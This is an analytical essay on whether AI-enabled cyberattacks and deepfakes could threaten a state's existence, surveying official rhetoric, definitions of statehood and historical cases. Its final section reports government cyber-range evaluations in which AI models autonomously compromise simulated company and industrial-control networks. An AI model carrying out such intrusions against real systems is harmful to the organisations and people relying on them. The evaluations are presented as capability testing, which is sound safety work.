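# Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfakes could be an existential threat to states

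## The claim and the argument behind it

Since the early 1990s, some officials and writers have warned that an attack on the networked computers that run power companies, banks, hospitals and government offices could stop a whole country from functioning. Some have gone further and called cyberattacks an existential threat to the state, meaning that they could end its independent existence or its ability to govern, with no foreseeable recovery. Artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened this claim, because AI models can now find flaws in software and carry out most of the steps of a break-in, and people with no special skill can use AI to forge a recording of a president or a general. But a country can survive a great deal of disruption, even when some of it is lethal, and those who make the claim have seldom explained why a cyberattack would cause more harm than a country could survive.

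### The terms

A cyberattack disrupts, damages or corrupts systems through computer networks, while cyber espionage uses the same networks to spy. People often confuse the two, partly because they begin in the same way. A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, written in late 2013 about an imaginary Iranian attack on the United States, divides such an attack into two stages: intruders break into a system and plant malicious software, then set it off later. A defender who catches them before they set it off cannot easily tell whether they were preparing sabotage or copying files. Other attacks need no break-in, such as the flood of internet traffic from Russia that knocked many of Estonia's public and private services offline in 2007.

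The word therefore covers a wide range of operations, and the existential claim concerns only the most severe. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has sorted offensive operations into five tiers, according to King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber*. In the lowest tier, hackers get into an adversary's devices and perhaps delete what they find. In the fourth, they do significant damage to a specific piece of infrastructure.

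Intruders often get into a system through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Once the maker issues a fix and the system's owner installs it, the intruder has to find another way in.

Once inside, an intruder's options depend on the kind of computer. Operational technology is the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power switches. Stuxnet, a sabotage program that the United States and Israel probably built, reached the computers controlling Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 and made the machines spin at erratic speeds until they broke. Iran lost up to a tenth of its enrichment capacity. In 2012, attackers whom American intelligence linked to Iran ruined 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi oil company. The damage was expensive, but a company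 can buy new computers faster than a country can replace specialised machinery. The distinction matters most for critical infrastructure, the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, payments, hospitals and telephones.

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Any harm comes from how people respond to deepfakes, not from damage to equipment. People may act on a fake they believe, or stop believing genuine recordings because they know fakes exist.

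### How cyber became an "existential" threat

American worries about computer networks began with foreign spies in the 1980s. *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson's critical study of these warnings, traces how the feared attacker then changed to terrorists in the 1990s, hostile states in the first months of George W. Bush's presidency, terrorists again after September 11, 2001, and then Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 war. The vocabulary was more stable, and Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) traces the phrases "cyber-Pearl Harbor" and "cyber-Armageddon" back to the early 1990s.

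The best-known description of cyber as an existential threat came from Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces. On September 13, 2011, he told an audience that the country faced two existential threats, according to Georgia Tech's *Joint Chiefs' Mullin Identifies Nuclear and Cyber as Major U.S. Security Threats* (2011). One was Russia's nuclear arsenal, which he thought the START arms-control treaty kept under control. The other was cyber, because, he said, "there are countries out there that are very good at it". He named the same two threats after he retired, in Fortune's *Adm. Mike Mullen* (2012), where he said that the chance of Russia using its weapons was as close to zero as it could be, and that the challenge with cyber was for leaders like him to understand it.

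Mullen did not rank the threats consistently. In another remark from 2011 he called cyber "the single biggest existential threat out there", while the headline on the Fortune interview gave the national debt as the biggest threat to American security. He was making a point about capability, and did not describe in any of these remarks how a cyberattack would end the United States. Jason Healey, a historian of cyber conflict, rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, but others in Washington spoke much as Mullen did. Martin Dempsey, Mullen's successor, warned in 2012 that a cyberattack "could stop our society in its tracks", and Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, warned of a "digital Pearl Harbor".

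A sceptical 2022 essay from the Cato Institute collects these remarks and adds that Nicole Perlroth, a New York Times reporter, routinely asked insiders when the catastrophe would come. They always told her 18 to 24 months, though she had started asking well over 100 months earlier. The essay also argues that the Pearl Harbor comparison, if it supports any fear about cyberattacks, supports fear of what a government might do in response. Japan's surprise attack in 1941 was a shock, but the US Navy repaired most of the damage quickly, and American factories working at their 1942 rate could have replaced the lost aircraft in three days. The larger consequence was that the United States entered a world war.

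The fullest official version of the nuclear comparison came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a board task force argued that a cyberattack had the potential for "existential consequence" because society depends on computer systems that also depend on one another. The task force wrote that a nuclear attack and a cyberattack would look very different, but "in the end, the existential impact to the United States is the same". It was more guarded elsewhere. AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense* quotes a passage in which the consequences are only "similar in some ways" to the nuclear threat of the Cold War, a much weaker claim that few people would dispute.

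Based on its comparison, the task force advised the Pentagon to keep the threat of a nuclear strike as a deterrent to a major cyberattack, according to Benton Institute's *Pentagon cyberdefenses weak, report warns*. The advice rested on a scenario that combined cyberattacks with conventional warfare, in which American forces would find their systems failing in the middle of a battle and be unable to respond properly. That scenario describes losing a war, rather than a society collapsing because of a power failure. The board's conclusions were not the official position of the Department of Defense.

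In its 2021 Integrated Review of foreign and defence policy, the UK government similarly reserved the right to revisit its assurances about nuclear weapons if emerging technologies came to pose a threat comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Prospect's *We all need to do our bit to tackle cyber threats* takes this as a hint that nuclear deterrence might extend to cyberattacks, and criticises it as a product of outdated Cold War analogies.

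### The AI version

In November 2025 Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on X that "this is going to destroy us", and sooner than people thought, unless AI regulation became a national priority immediately. He was reacting to news, reported in Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here*, that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to target about 30 organisations. The operation was espionage, and China had already kept access to large parts of American critical infrastructure for years, so the new element was how much of the work AI could do. Murphy did not explain how the destruction would happen.

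In 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington published *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* by Andrew Faulhaber, a visiting fellow there. It opens with an imagined crisis in the United States in 2030. The power is out across the country. Nobody can get money from a bank or buy food or fuel, flights are grounded, traffic lights and telephones are dead, and hospitals have only hours before their ventilators stop. The government suspects a huge cyberattack but does not know who launched it. Faulhaber called this "unnervingly plausible" for two reasons. Anthropic had decided not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public because it was so good at hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos completed 73% of expert tasks in "capture the flag" exercises, where a hacker has to break into a practice system and retrieve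 a hidden piece of text.

Both grounds concern skill at breaking in. Faulhaber did not estimate how long the power would stay off. He did report that more than 7,000 power plants feed three independent grids in the continental United States. An attacker would have to bring down all three to cause a national blackout, which makes the opening scene harder to bring about. He also did not call the threat existential. He wrote about how to get through the first days, and he thought that a government with better coordination and closer ties to private companies could do so and then decide how to respond.

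The word "existential" does appear in a headline in The Stack, *AI cyberattacks will wreak "existential" damage, Ministry of Defence warns*. It is accompanied by a photograph of a 1953 nuclear test and one sentence in which the ministry says that no cyber operation has yet caused large-scale death or destruction, but that future ones may well cause significant collateral damage. That sentence is shortened from one in the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), a 456-page foresight study of the period to 2055 that does not represent official policy.

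The full text, *GST 7* (2024), says the danger comes from offensive cyber actions "with insufficient technical precision", a qualification that the press version left out. The ministry's analysts were worried about clumsy attacks that hit bystanders, and they thought the damage might be "on a scale almost impossible to calculate". But just before this they had written that few states can mount large and precise operations, and that the next three decades would probably bring a trend towards low-level sabotage and influence campaigns. The sentence about this danger contains neither "AI" nor "existential". The word "existential" doesn't appear anywhere in the chapter on cyberspace, though it does appear elsewhere in the study, for example in the title of one of five scenarios for the future world order. On this evidence, the ministry did not make the claim that the headline attributes to it.

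### The case against doomsday talk

Similar headlines appeared in November 2024, when British newspapers reported that a cabinet minister, Pat McFadden, would tell a NATO conference that Vladimir Putin was ready to "cripple Britain" with cyberattacks. In the speech itself, McFadden said that Russia could turn off the lights for millions, but in the context of its attacks on Ukraine. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, used the episode to argue that such language is harmful because it draws attention away from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), espionage and the patchy use of basic protections. It also argued that the language flatters Russia, whose information campaigns aim to make Western countries feel vulnerable.

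Lawson makes a more fundamental criticism, of the scenarios themselves. By a "cyber-doom scenario" he means a hypothetical story in which attacks cause critical infrastructure to collapse on a large scale, followed by economic, social or even civilisational collapse. He regards these stories as the latest form of an old Western fear of technology out of control. Drawing on military history and the sociology of disasters, he argues that the last step, from broken infrastructure to a broken society, is unrealistic. He also thinks the stories lead to bad policy, because they encourage control, militarisation and centralisation when resilience and local self-organisation would work better. Faulhaber's remedies include a lead agency with more authority over the rest of government, so he and Lawson disagree about the response as well as the threat.

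The record of failed predictions is evidence against the claim, but the harm done by the warnings is not. Chatham House noted in 2024 that none of the predicted systemic collapses had happened, even in Ukraine, where Russia had a strong motive to cause one. Thirty years of failed predictions are good evidence about human hackers using the tools of those years, but weaker evidence about attackers with AI, because the newer warnings rest on the tools having changed. Lawson's argument about the last step applies better to AI-enabled attacks, because it concerns how people behave in a disaster, which an attacker's use of AI does not obviously change.

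### The argument in five premises

Nobody quoted so far set out the argument in full. To get from "AI is good at hacking" to "AI-enabled cyberattacks could end a state", something like the following has to be true:

1. AI lets attackers break into the systems a state depends on.
2. A break-in can cause disruption that is both widespread and lasting.
3. Defence and recovery cannot keep pace.
4. Someone able to mount such an attack would do so, or would lose control of the tool.
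5. The result would meet the threshold for ending a state.

Murphy and Faulhaber relied almost entirely on evidence for the first premise. The Defense Science Board's point about interdependence concerns the second, because if hospitals, banks and telephones all need electricity, one failure can cause many others. Mullen's remark about capable countries bears on the fourth, but a state that could do this to a rival may not intend to, and it also has to consider how the rival would retaliate. Faulhaber's worry that terrorists and lone individuals may soon have the same ability avoids that objection. So does the British analysts' worry about imprecise attacks, since an attacker might bring down a country by accident. The word "existential" adds the fifth premise, because the blackout Faulhaber describes could kill a great many people and still leave the United States with a government, an army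 and its borders.

Two other routes could lead to the same outcome without a long blackout. One is through deepfakes. If enough citizens can no longer tell real statements from forged ones, they might stop believing election results, official orders or emergency warnings, and their government may lose the ability to govern. The Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) makes a milder claim, that deepfakes and disinformation will make it harder to distinguish truth from falsehood and that deliberate campaigns could weaken trust in authorities. It does not go as far as predicting collapse. Its list of unlikely but high-impact developments includes general war in space and megacities with their own military power, but not a state falling to cyberattacks or deepfakes.

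The other route is war. A cyberattack or a forged recording could convince a government that an enemy had begun a war, and it might respond with missiles. An invader could also use cyberattacks to weaken a country's defences before attacking. The 2013 Cato chapter judged that a major cyberattack on the United States would probably not be catastrophic in itself, but that a hasty overreaction could make the damage considerably worse, and that it might take weeks or months to establish who was responsible. The board's advice about nuclear deterrence is also relevant, because if a government threatens a nuclear response to a cyberattack, a cyberattack can lead to nuclear war. The threat to the state would then be literally existential, although the destruction would come from the missiles rather than the cyberattack.

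### Why a chain is weaker than its links

Each of the five premises can sound reasonable while the conclusion remains unlikely, because all five have to hold together. The chance that they do is the product of five numbers:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability that the first premise is true, and each later p is the probability that its premise is true if all the earlier ones are. If each is one half, P is 1/32, or about 3%. For the whole argument to be as likely as not, each would have to be about 87%.

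People with quite different opinions can arrive at the same overall probability. Someone who gives four of the premises a 90% chance and the remaining one 5% gets about 3%, as does someone who gives all five 50%. These two people disagree about how likely each premise is, and different evidence would change their minds.

The total risk is higher than 3% because the other routes add to it. If, for illustration, deepfakes and war each had the same 3% chance of ending a state, and the three routes were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 9%. It would be lower if the routes tended to occur together, as they might in a single crisis between two countries.

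There is also reason to distrust the method, because splitting a claim into steps tends to push the estimate down. People are reluctant to assign 95% to anything uncertain, so they choose a number nearer the middle, and multiplying enough middling numbers makes almost any event look improbable. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016, but in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver had calculated that he had about a 2% chance, assuming even odds at each of six stages he would have to survive.

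A related mistake is to estimate each premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises are true. If AI can break into power grids at will, defenders are probably already struggling, so the third premise should have a higher probability than it would on its own. Increasing it from 50% to 80% raises the total from 3% to 5%.

Stories, by contrast, can make an event seem more likely than it is. Details like the dead traffic lights and failing ventilators in Faulhaber's 2030 make the blackout easier to imagine, but each one makes the whole story less likely because it is one more thing that has to happen.

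## What would count as an existential threat to a state

The fifth premise needs a threshold, which depends on the definition of a state. Lawyers and sociologists use different definitions, and a country can meet the legal one for decades without meeting the sociological one. A cyberattack might therefore end a state in one sense but not the other.

### Two definitions of a state

International lawyers usually begin with the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among countries in the Americas. It lists four qualifications for statehood: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Lawyers apply the list strictly to territories seeking statehood, which have to show that their government is in control, and more leniently to existing states. An established state whose government collapses normally keeps its legal existence,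 its treaties and its seat at the United Nations.

The other standard definition comes from a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, who described a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. He meant that most people accept the state's police, courts and army as the only bodies entitled to use force or to let others use it, even though criminals use it too. A state fails this test when warlords tax the roads and settle disputes across much of the country, even if it still has diplomats at the United Nations.

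Hacking cannot take away a state's population or borders, and a government with no working computers can still send an ambassador abroad. Weber's monopoly on legitimate force is more vulnerable, because it depends on soldiers and police receiving their pay and orders, and on the public believing those orders are genuine. The claim that a cyberattack could end a state is therefore more plausible under Weber's definition.

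### How often states die

In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) defined state death as a state formally losing control of its foreign policy to another state. Poland lost that control to Austria, Prussia and Russia in the late eighteenth century, and Korea lost it to Japan early in the twentieth. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, even though the world had only about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently at some point.

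An earlier article, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, and that military power had little to do with survival. According to Knowt's unsigned study notes on the article, she counted 202 states between 1816 and 1992, of which 50 died, 35 of them violently. That would mean 17% of states died violently, not a quarter. Totals like these depend heavily on which places count as states. Griffiths (2025) objects that the standard lists leave Africa, Asia and the Middle East blank for the nineteenth century, so they probably miss many states that European empires destroyed.

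Fazal wrote in a 2004 article that violent state death "virtually ceases" after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but more than 30 years passed before Russia tried to take all of Ukraine. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, even though the United States did not change their borders. She credits the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted and other countries wrote into the UN Charter and regional treaties. If the norm weakens, the low rate since 1945 will be a poor guide to the future.

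There is some dispute about whether this decline happened. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, looked only at the developing world and found no fall in the death rate of sovereign states after 1945. The rate did fall for what he calls territorial contenders, groups that run territory much as a state would but lack diplomatic recognition. Lemke defines state death more broadly than Fazal does, so their results are hard to compare directly.

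By Fazal's definition, a cyberattack alone could hardly kill a state, because another state has to take control. But in discussing the norm, she cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argued that secure borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend those borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. Since 1945, then, a state has been able to lose most of its ability to govern without being conquered. Fazal's definition therefore seems too narrow here, and an existential threat has to include the loss of most of a state's ability to govern as well as the loss of its independence.

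### Four things that can end

People who call a threat to a state existential may mean the loss of its population, its independence, its constitutional order or its current government.

Governments often fall without any danger to the state or its constitution. In March 2004, for example, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and three days later Spain's ruling party lost an election it had expected to win. France lost a constitutional order in 1958, when an army revolt over Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic and Charles de Gaulle returned to write a new constitution, but France remained an independent country with much the same civil service. East Germany stopped being an independent state in 1990, when it joined West Germany, and its people lived on under another state. The death of most of a population is a different kind of event, and states can survive very large numbers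 of deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people worldwide without ending any state.

None of these is an existential risk in the standard sense, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In a 2002 paper, he sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a recession in one country as local and endurable, a genocide as local and terminal, and only risks that were both global and terminal as existential. The end of one state would be local, and its citizens would often survive it. Nearly all of the roughly 290 million people living in the Soviet Union in its last year survived its dissolution.

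Richard Posner, an American judge, used the word "catastrophe" more loosely in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He meant an improbable event whose harm would be so great and sudden that it would seem to break with everything before it, though he was most interested in events that might end the human race. A blackout across the United States lasting for months would be a catastrophe in his broader sense, even if the state survived.

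### "Existential threat" as a political claim

Governments have an interest in blurring these distinctions, since a ruler about to lose power can ask for more help by saying that the nation is about to perish. The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars, built a theory around this kind of claim. *Desecuritising cybersecurity* (Burton and Lain, 2020) traces the school to Barry Buzan's work in the 1990s, which widened the study of security from armies to five sectors: military, political, societal, economic and environmental.

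Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security*. Someone with authority claims that a valued thing, such as a nation or a currency, faces an existential threat, and that saving it requires emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. The issue is securitized only when the audience accepts this claim, whether or not the threat is real. The speaker can then justify secrecy, conscription or spending that would otherwise meet resistance.

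Admiral Mullen's remarks fit the pattern. He had authority, he described a threat to the United States, and within two years a Pentagon advisory board was recommending nuclear deterrence against cyberattacks. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had used the Pentagon's alarm about hackers as an example in 1998, but they expected it to have little effect outside the computer field. Burton and Lain think that view has become untenable. They argue that officials securitized cyberspace in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and that as a result military and intelligence agencies took a leading role, classified too much information and paid too little attention to how attacks affect hospitals and other civilian services. They also cite Gomez and Villar, who found that decision-makers often respond to cyberattacks based on false assumptions, which phrases like "digital Pearl Harbor" help create.

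Thierry Balzacq, a Belgian political scientist, objected in 2005 that some dangers can hurt people whether or not anyone calls them threats. Floods are one example. The 1998 book already contained a partial reply, which used the example of foreign tanks crossing a border. Whether the tanks are hostile depends on the relationship between the two countries, because they might belong to a peacekeeping force. That is a fair point about tanks, but it doesn't help much with floods or a failed power station.

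The two positions are compatible if securitization is a theory about how people use the label. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's leaders said that the country's existence was at stake, declared martial law and barred most men between 18 and 60 from leaving. This was a textbook case of securitization, and the leaders were right about the threat. Because the word "existential" is politically useful, there is reason to ask officials who use it for evidence, but its usefulness doesn't show that they are wrong.

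### Five hard cases

#### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and announced within a week that it had annexed the country. By Weber's test the Kuwaiti state had ceased to exist, because Iraqi soldiers held the territory, but it survived legally. The emir and his ministers ran a government in exile from Saudi Arabia, and the UN Security Council declared the annexation void. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out in February 1991.

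The invasion still seems to count as an existential threat even though Kuwait got its country back. "No recovery in sight" has to refer to what people could reasonably expect at the time, and in August 1990 Kuwait had no means of recovering by itself. Requiring permanent loss would exclude too much, since about half of the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, according to Fazal. It would also exclude Poland, which came back after 123 years.

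#### The Soviet Union, 1991

The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, one of the world's largest armies and working power stations when it broke up into fifteen countries. It broke up because its republics were no longer willing to accept rule from Moscow. In Ukraine, more than 90% of voters chose independence in December 1991.

The Soviet breakup does not fit Fazal's 2022 definition, because no other state took over Soviet foreign policy. It does fit the definition in her 2007 book, which also covers a state that "breaks up into multiple, new states". Russia took over the Soviet seat at the UN, and lawyers generally treat it as the same legal person as the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union lost about half its population and fourteen of its fifteen republics, so in any ordinary sense it ended. Its breakup is more relevant to deepfakes and public trust than to blackouts,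 because it happened while the country's infrastructure still worked.

#### Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, as the president fled. The Islamic Republic and its 2004 constitution were gone within a day. Afghanistan's borders did not change, and the Taliban soon controlled more of the country than the republic had. No foreign government formally recognised their rule until Russia did in July 2025.

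By Fazal's definition, Afghanistan survived 2021 because no other state had taken over, although it had died when the United States occupied it twenty years earlier. Lemke, in *State-Making Lessons For International Relations Research*, instead defines a state as the "permanent institutional core" beneath changing governments, and he counts a revolution that replaces this core as a state death. By that definition, Cuba died in the late 1950s and a second Cuban state replaced it. It is simpler to say that Afghanistan lost its constitutional order but kept its state. The state's survival did little to help judges or schoolgirls in Kabul, which is a good reason to give the loss of a constitutional order its own category.

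#### Somalia after 1991

In Somalia the political order collapsed and nothing replaced it. Rebels drove out the dictator, Siad Barre, in January 1991, and militias then fought over the capital. The country had no permanent central government until 2012, and even that government did not control all of its territory. Somalia remained a state under international law throughout.

Somalia never died in Fazal's sense, since no other state took it over. Lemke, in *How States Die*, dates its death to 1991, and Weber's definition gives the same result. So does the definition of an existential threat used here, because the state lost its ability to govern and nobody in the early 1990s could see how it would recover. If a cyberattack ever ended a state without a war, the result would probably look more like Somalia than like Kuwait.

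#### Puerto Rico, 2017

Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's entire power grid on September 20, 2017. About 3.4 million people lost electricity, and the last of them got it back roughly eleven months later, after the longest blackout in American history. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months. The population fell by around 130,000, or 4%, within a year.

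Puerto Rico, a United States territory, had no sovereignty to lose, but its government, courts and police continued to function. The governor resigned in 2019 after leaked messages set off mass protests, in which anger about the hurricane played a part, and the island held its 2020 election on schedule. The case gives a rough idea of how much a society can lose without losing its political order. It is limited, though, because the rest of the United States still had electricity and could send fuel, engineers and money.

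### Why the loss of services so rarely ends a state

The argument that modern societies are too interdependent to survive a shock is about a century old. Lawson's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* quotes the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1925 that a modern state's complexity made it highly sensitive to a sudden blow from the air. Other air-power theorists predicted panic and paralysis. The Second World War tested these predictions more severely than any cyberattack could, and most of them proved wrong. Britain, Germany and Italy all increased their electricity generation during the war. In Hiroshima, survivors and officials restored power to some areas within a day of the atomic bomb, and staff from the city's 12 banks gathered in one branch and began making payments.

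Lawson assumes for the sake of argument that hackers could destroy infrastructure on a large scale, and asks what would follow. The blackout of August 2003 affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada for up to two days and cost between four and ten billion dollars, but ordinary New Yorkers directed traffic and crime did not spike. Sociologists who studied Hurricane Katrina found some looting, but far more people helping one another. Over decades of such research, sociologists have found that group panic is rare.

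Lawson's account is too optimistic in places. He writes that the 2003 blackout caused few if any deaths, but a later statistical study by Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone. Japan did surrender within days of the second atomic bomb, and it did not regain control of its foreign policy until 1952. His cases are also mostly short or local. They are good evidence that people behave well when the power fails, but weak evidence that a government could feed a whole country through months without it.

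Iraq in 1991 is a better test of that. By the end of the Gulf War, coalition bombing had cut the country's electricity generation to about 4% of its pre-war level, and a UN mission described the results as "near-apocalyptic". Water and sewage plants failed, and disease spread. In March, after Iraq's defeat, rebels seized most of the provinces. Saddam Hussein still put down the revolt in the centre and south within weeks, though he lost control of the Kurdish north. His government lasted another twelve years, until an invading army removed it.

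Lemke argues that a state survives through its capacity to govern and collect revenue, and through its legitimacy, meaning that its people accept it as appropriate. A blackout directly reduces capacity, but the parts that matter most for holding power need little electricity. Soldiers with rifles, trucks and radios can keep control of a city in the dark. Saddam relied almost entirely on this kind of force. Where a state has more legitimacy, people are also likely to obey emergency orders without soldiers to enforce them. They may even rally to the government, especially if they blame a foreign enemy.

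A disaster is more dangerous to a state when people already doubt the state and have an alternative. In November 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan, and the military government, a thousand miles away in West Pakistan, was slow to help. A party demanding autonomy for the east won the election a month later. The generals refused to let it take office, a war followed, and with India's help East Pakistan became Bangladesh, though the western half survived as Pakistan. Pakistan had neglected its eastern half for years, so the cyclone was not the only cause of the breakup, but it made the grievance much worse just before the election.

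### A ladder of severity

These outcomes can be arranged in five steps, from the least to the most serious for the state.

| Step | What happens | Example without hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Some services fail for hours or days, and people work around the problem | New York's blackouts in the 1930s |
| National emergency | The government needs special powers or outside help, but the country as a whole still functions | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |
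| National catastrophe | Thousands die, or essential services fail for months across much of the country, while the state still governs | Iraq's loss of electricity in 1991 |
| Loss of the constitutional order | The rules about who holds power collapse, but someone still governs an independent country | France in 1958, Afghanistan in 2021 |
| End of the state | The country loses its independence or its ability to govern, with no recovery in sight | Kuwait in 1990, the Soviet Union in 1991, Somalia in 1991 |

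Only the last step of the ladder meets the definition of an existential threat to a state. A declaration of emergency is weak evidence of how severe an attack was, because governments choose when to declare one. Costa Rica did so in 2022 after criminals locked its ministries' files. The ladder also does not rank events by how many people they kill. Hurricane Maria killed far more people than the end of the Fourth Republic did, and most people would rather live through the end of the republic than the hurricane.

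A state does not have to climb the steps in order. The Soviet Union reached the top step without a blackout. Iraq spent months on the third step and went no further. Faulhaber's imagined blackout of 2030 would be a national catastrophe if it lasted. It would push the state higher only if people stopped obeying the government or someone else replaced it.

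## Whether AI can break into the systems a state depends on

The first premise is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can let an AI model attack a practice network and see how far it gets. Most of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tested Mythos on capture-the-flag exercises. By December 2026 the best models could take over a fairly well-protected company network without human help, if nobody was actively monitoring and defending it. Real attackers, however, have mostly used AI to steal data through weaknesses that defenders already knew about.

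### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI models can practise attacks without harming anyone. Testers connect virtual computers as a real organisation might, then give the model an objective and a starting point, such as one machine with some access to the network. The model issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next one, sometimes for many hours. A run counts as solved only if the model reaches the final objective, for example control of the whole network. Testers also record how many steps towards that objective the model completed.

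Ranges are harder than capture-the-flag exercises because one failed step can block everything after it. Suppose an attack has 32 equally difficult steps. A model that passes each step 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its runs, and one that passes each step 98% of the time would finish about 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, so this is a rough guide, but it helps explain why models can fail a range for years and then suddenly start solving it.

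Results also depend on how much text a model is allowed to read and write during a test. Testers limit this because each token, a short piece of text, costs money. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its first ranges, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known early range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company with about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

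OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It finished 2 of 10 runs at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A later analysis, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. Ten runs are too few to rank the models. If two equally good models finished nine of their twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more runs over a third of the time. But no model before Mythos Preview had finished the range even once, and that change is much too clear to be luck.

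AISI sees AI models' hacking skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, an AI company can't keep its models from becoming good at hacking just by leaving hacking out of their training.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to power stations and waterworks because it includes operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version solved the range in 3 of 10 runs.

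Both ranges were easy targets. AISI had deliberately built vulnerabilities into them, the attacker began with access to the network, and nobody was defending it. The tests also did not penalize a model for setting off alarms that would have alerted a real security team. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

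### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, not a power system as the name might suggest. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network, and they received no hints.

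AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. The times and costs below are medians for solved runs.

| Model | Runs solved | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that humans spent five months building the range, not attacking it. Some news coverage had mistakenly said that the model did in five hours what took humans five months.

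How the models got in may matter more than how quickly they did it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could get far by recognising a known weakness and applying a known technique.

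#### What made the test easier or harder than a real attack

The network ran automatic security software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the computers had only the security updates available before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break in to reach. AISI therefore regards the models as having started with a foothold inside the company, though they had no passwords.

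Some of the differences worked against the models. They had no internet access and no human expert to steer them. The network was small and lacked the cloud services, employees to deceive and forgotten old machines that can give an intruder a way into a real company. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for these reasons and because a larger budget might have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time.

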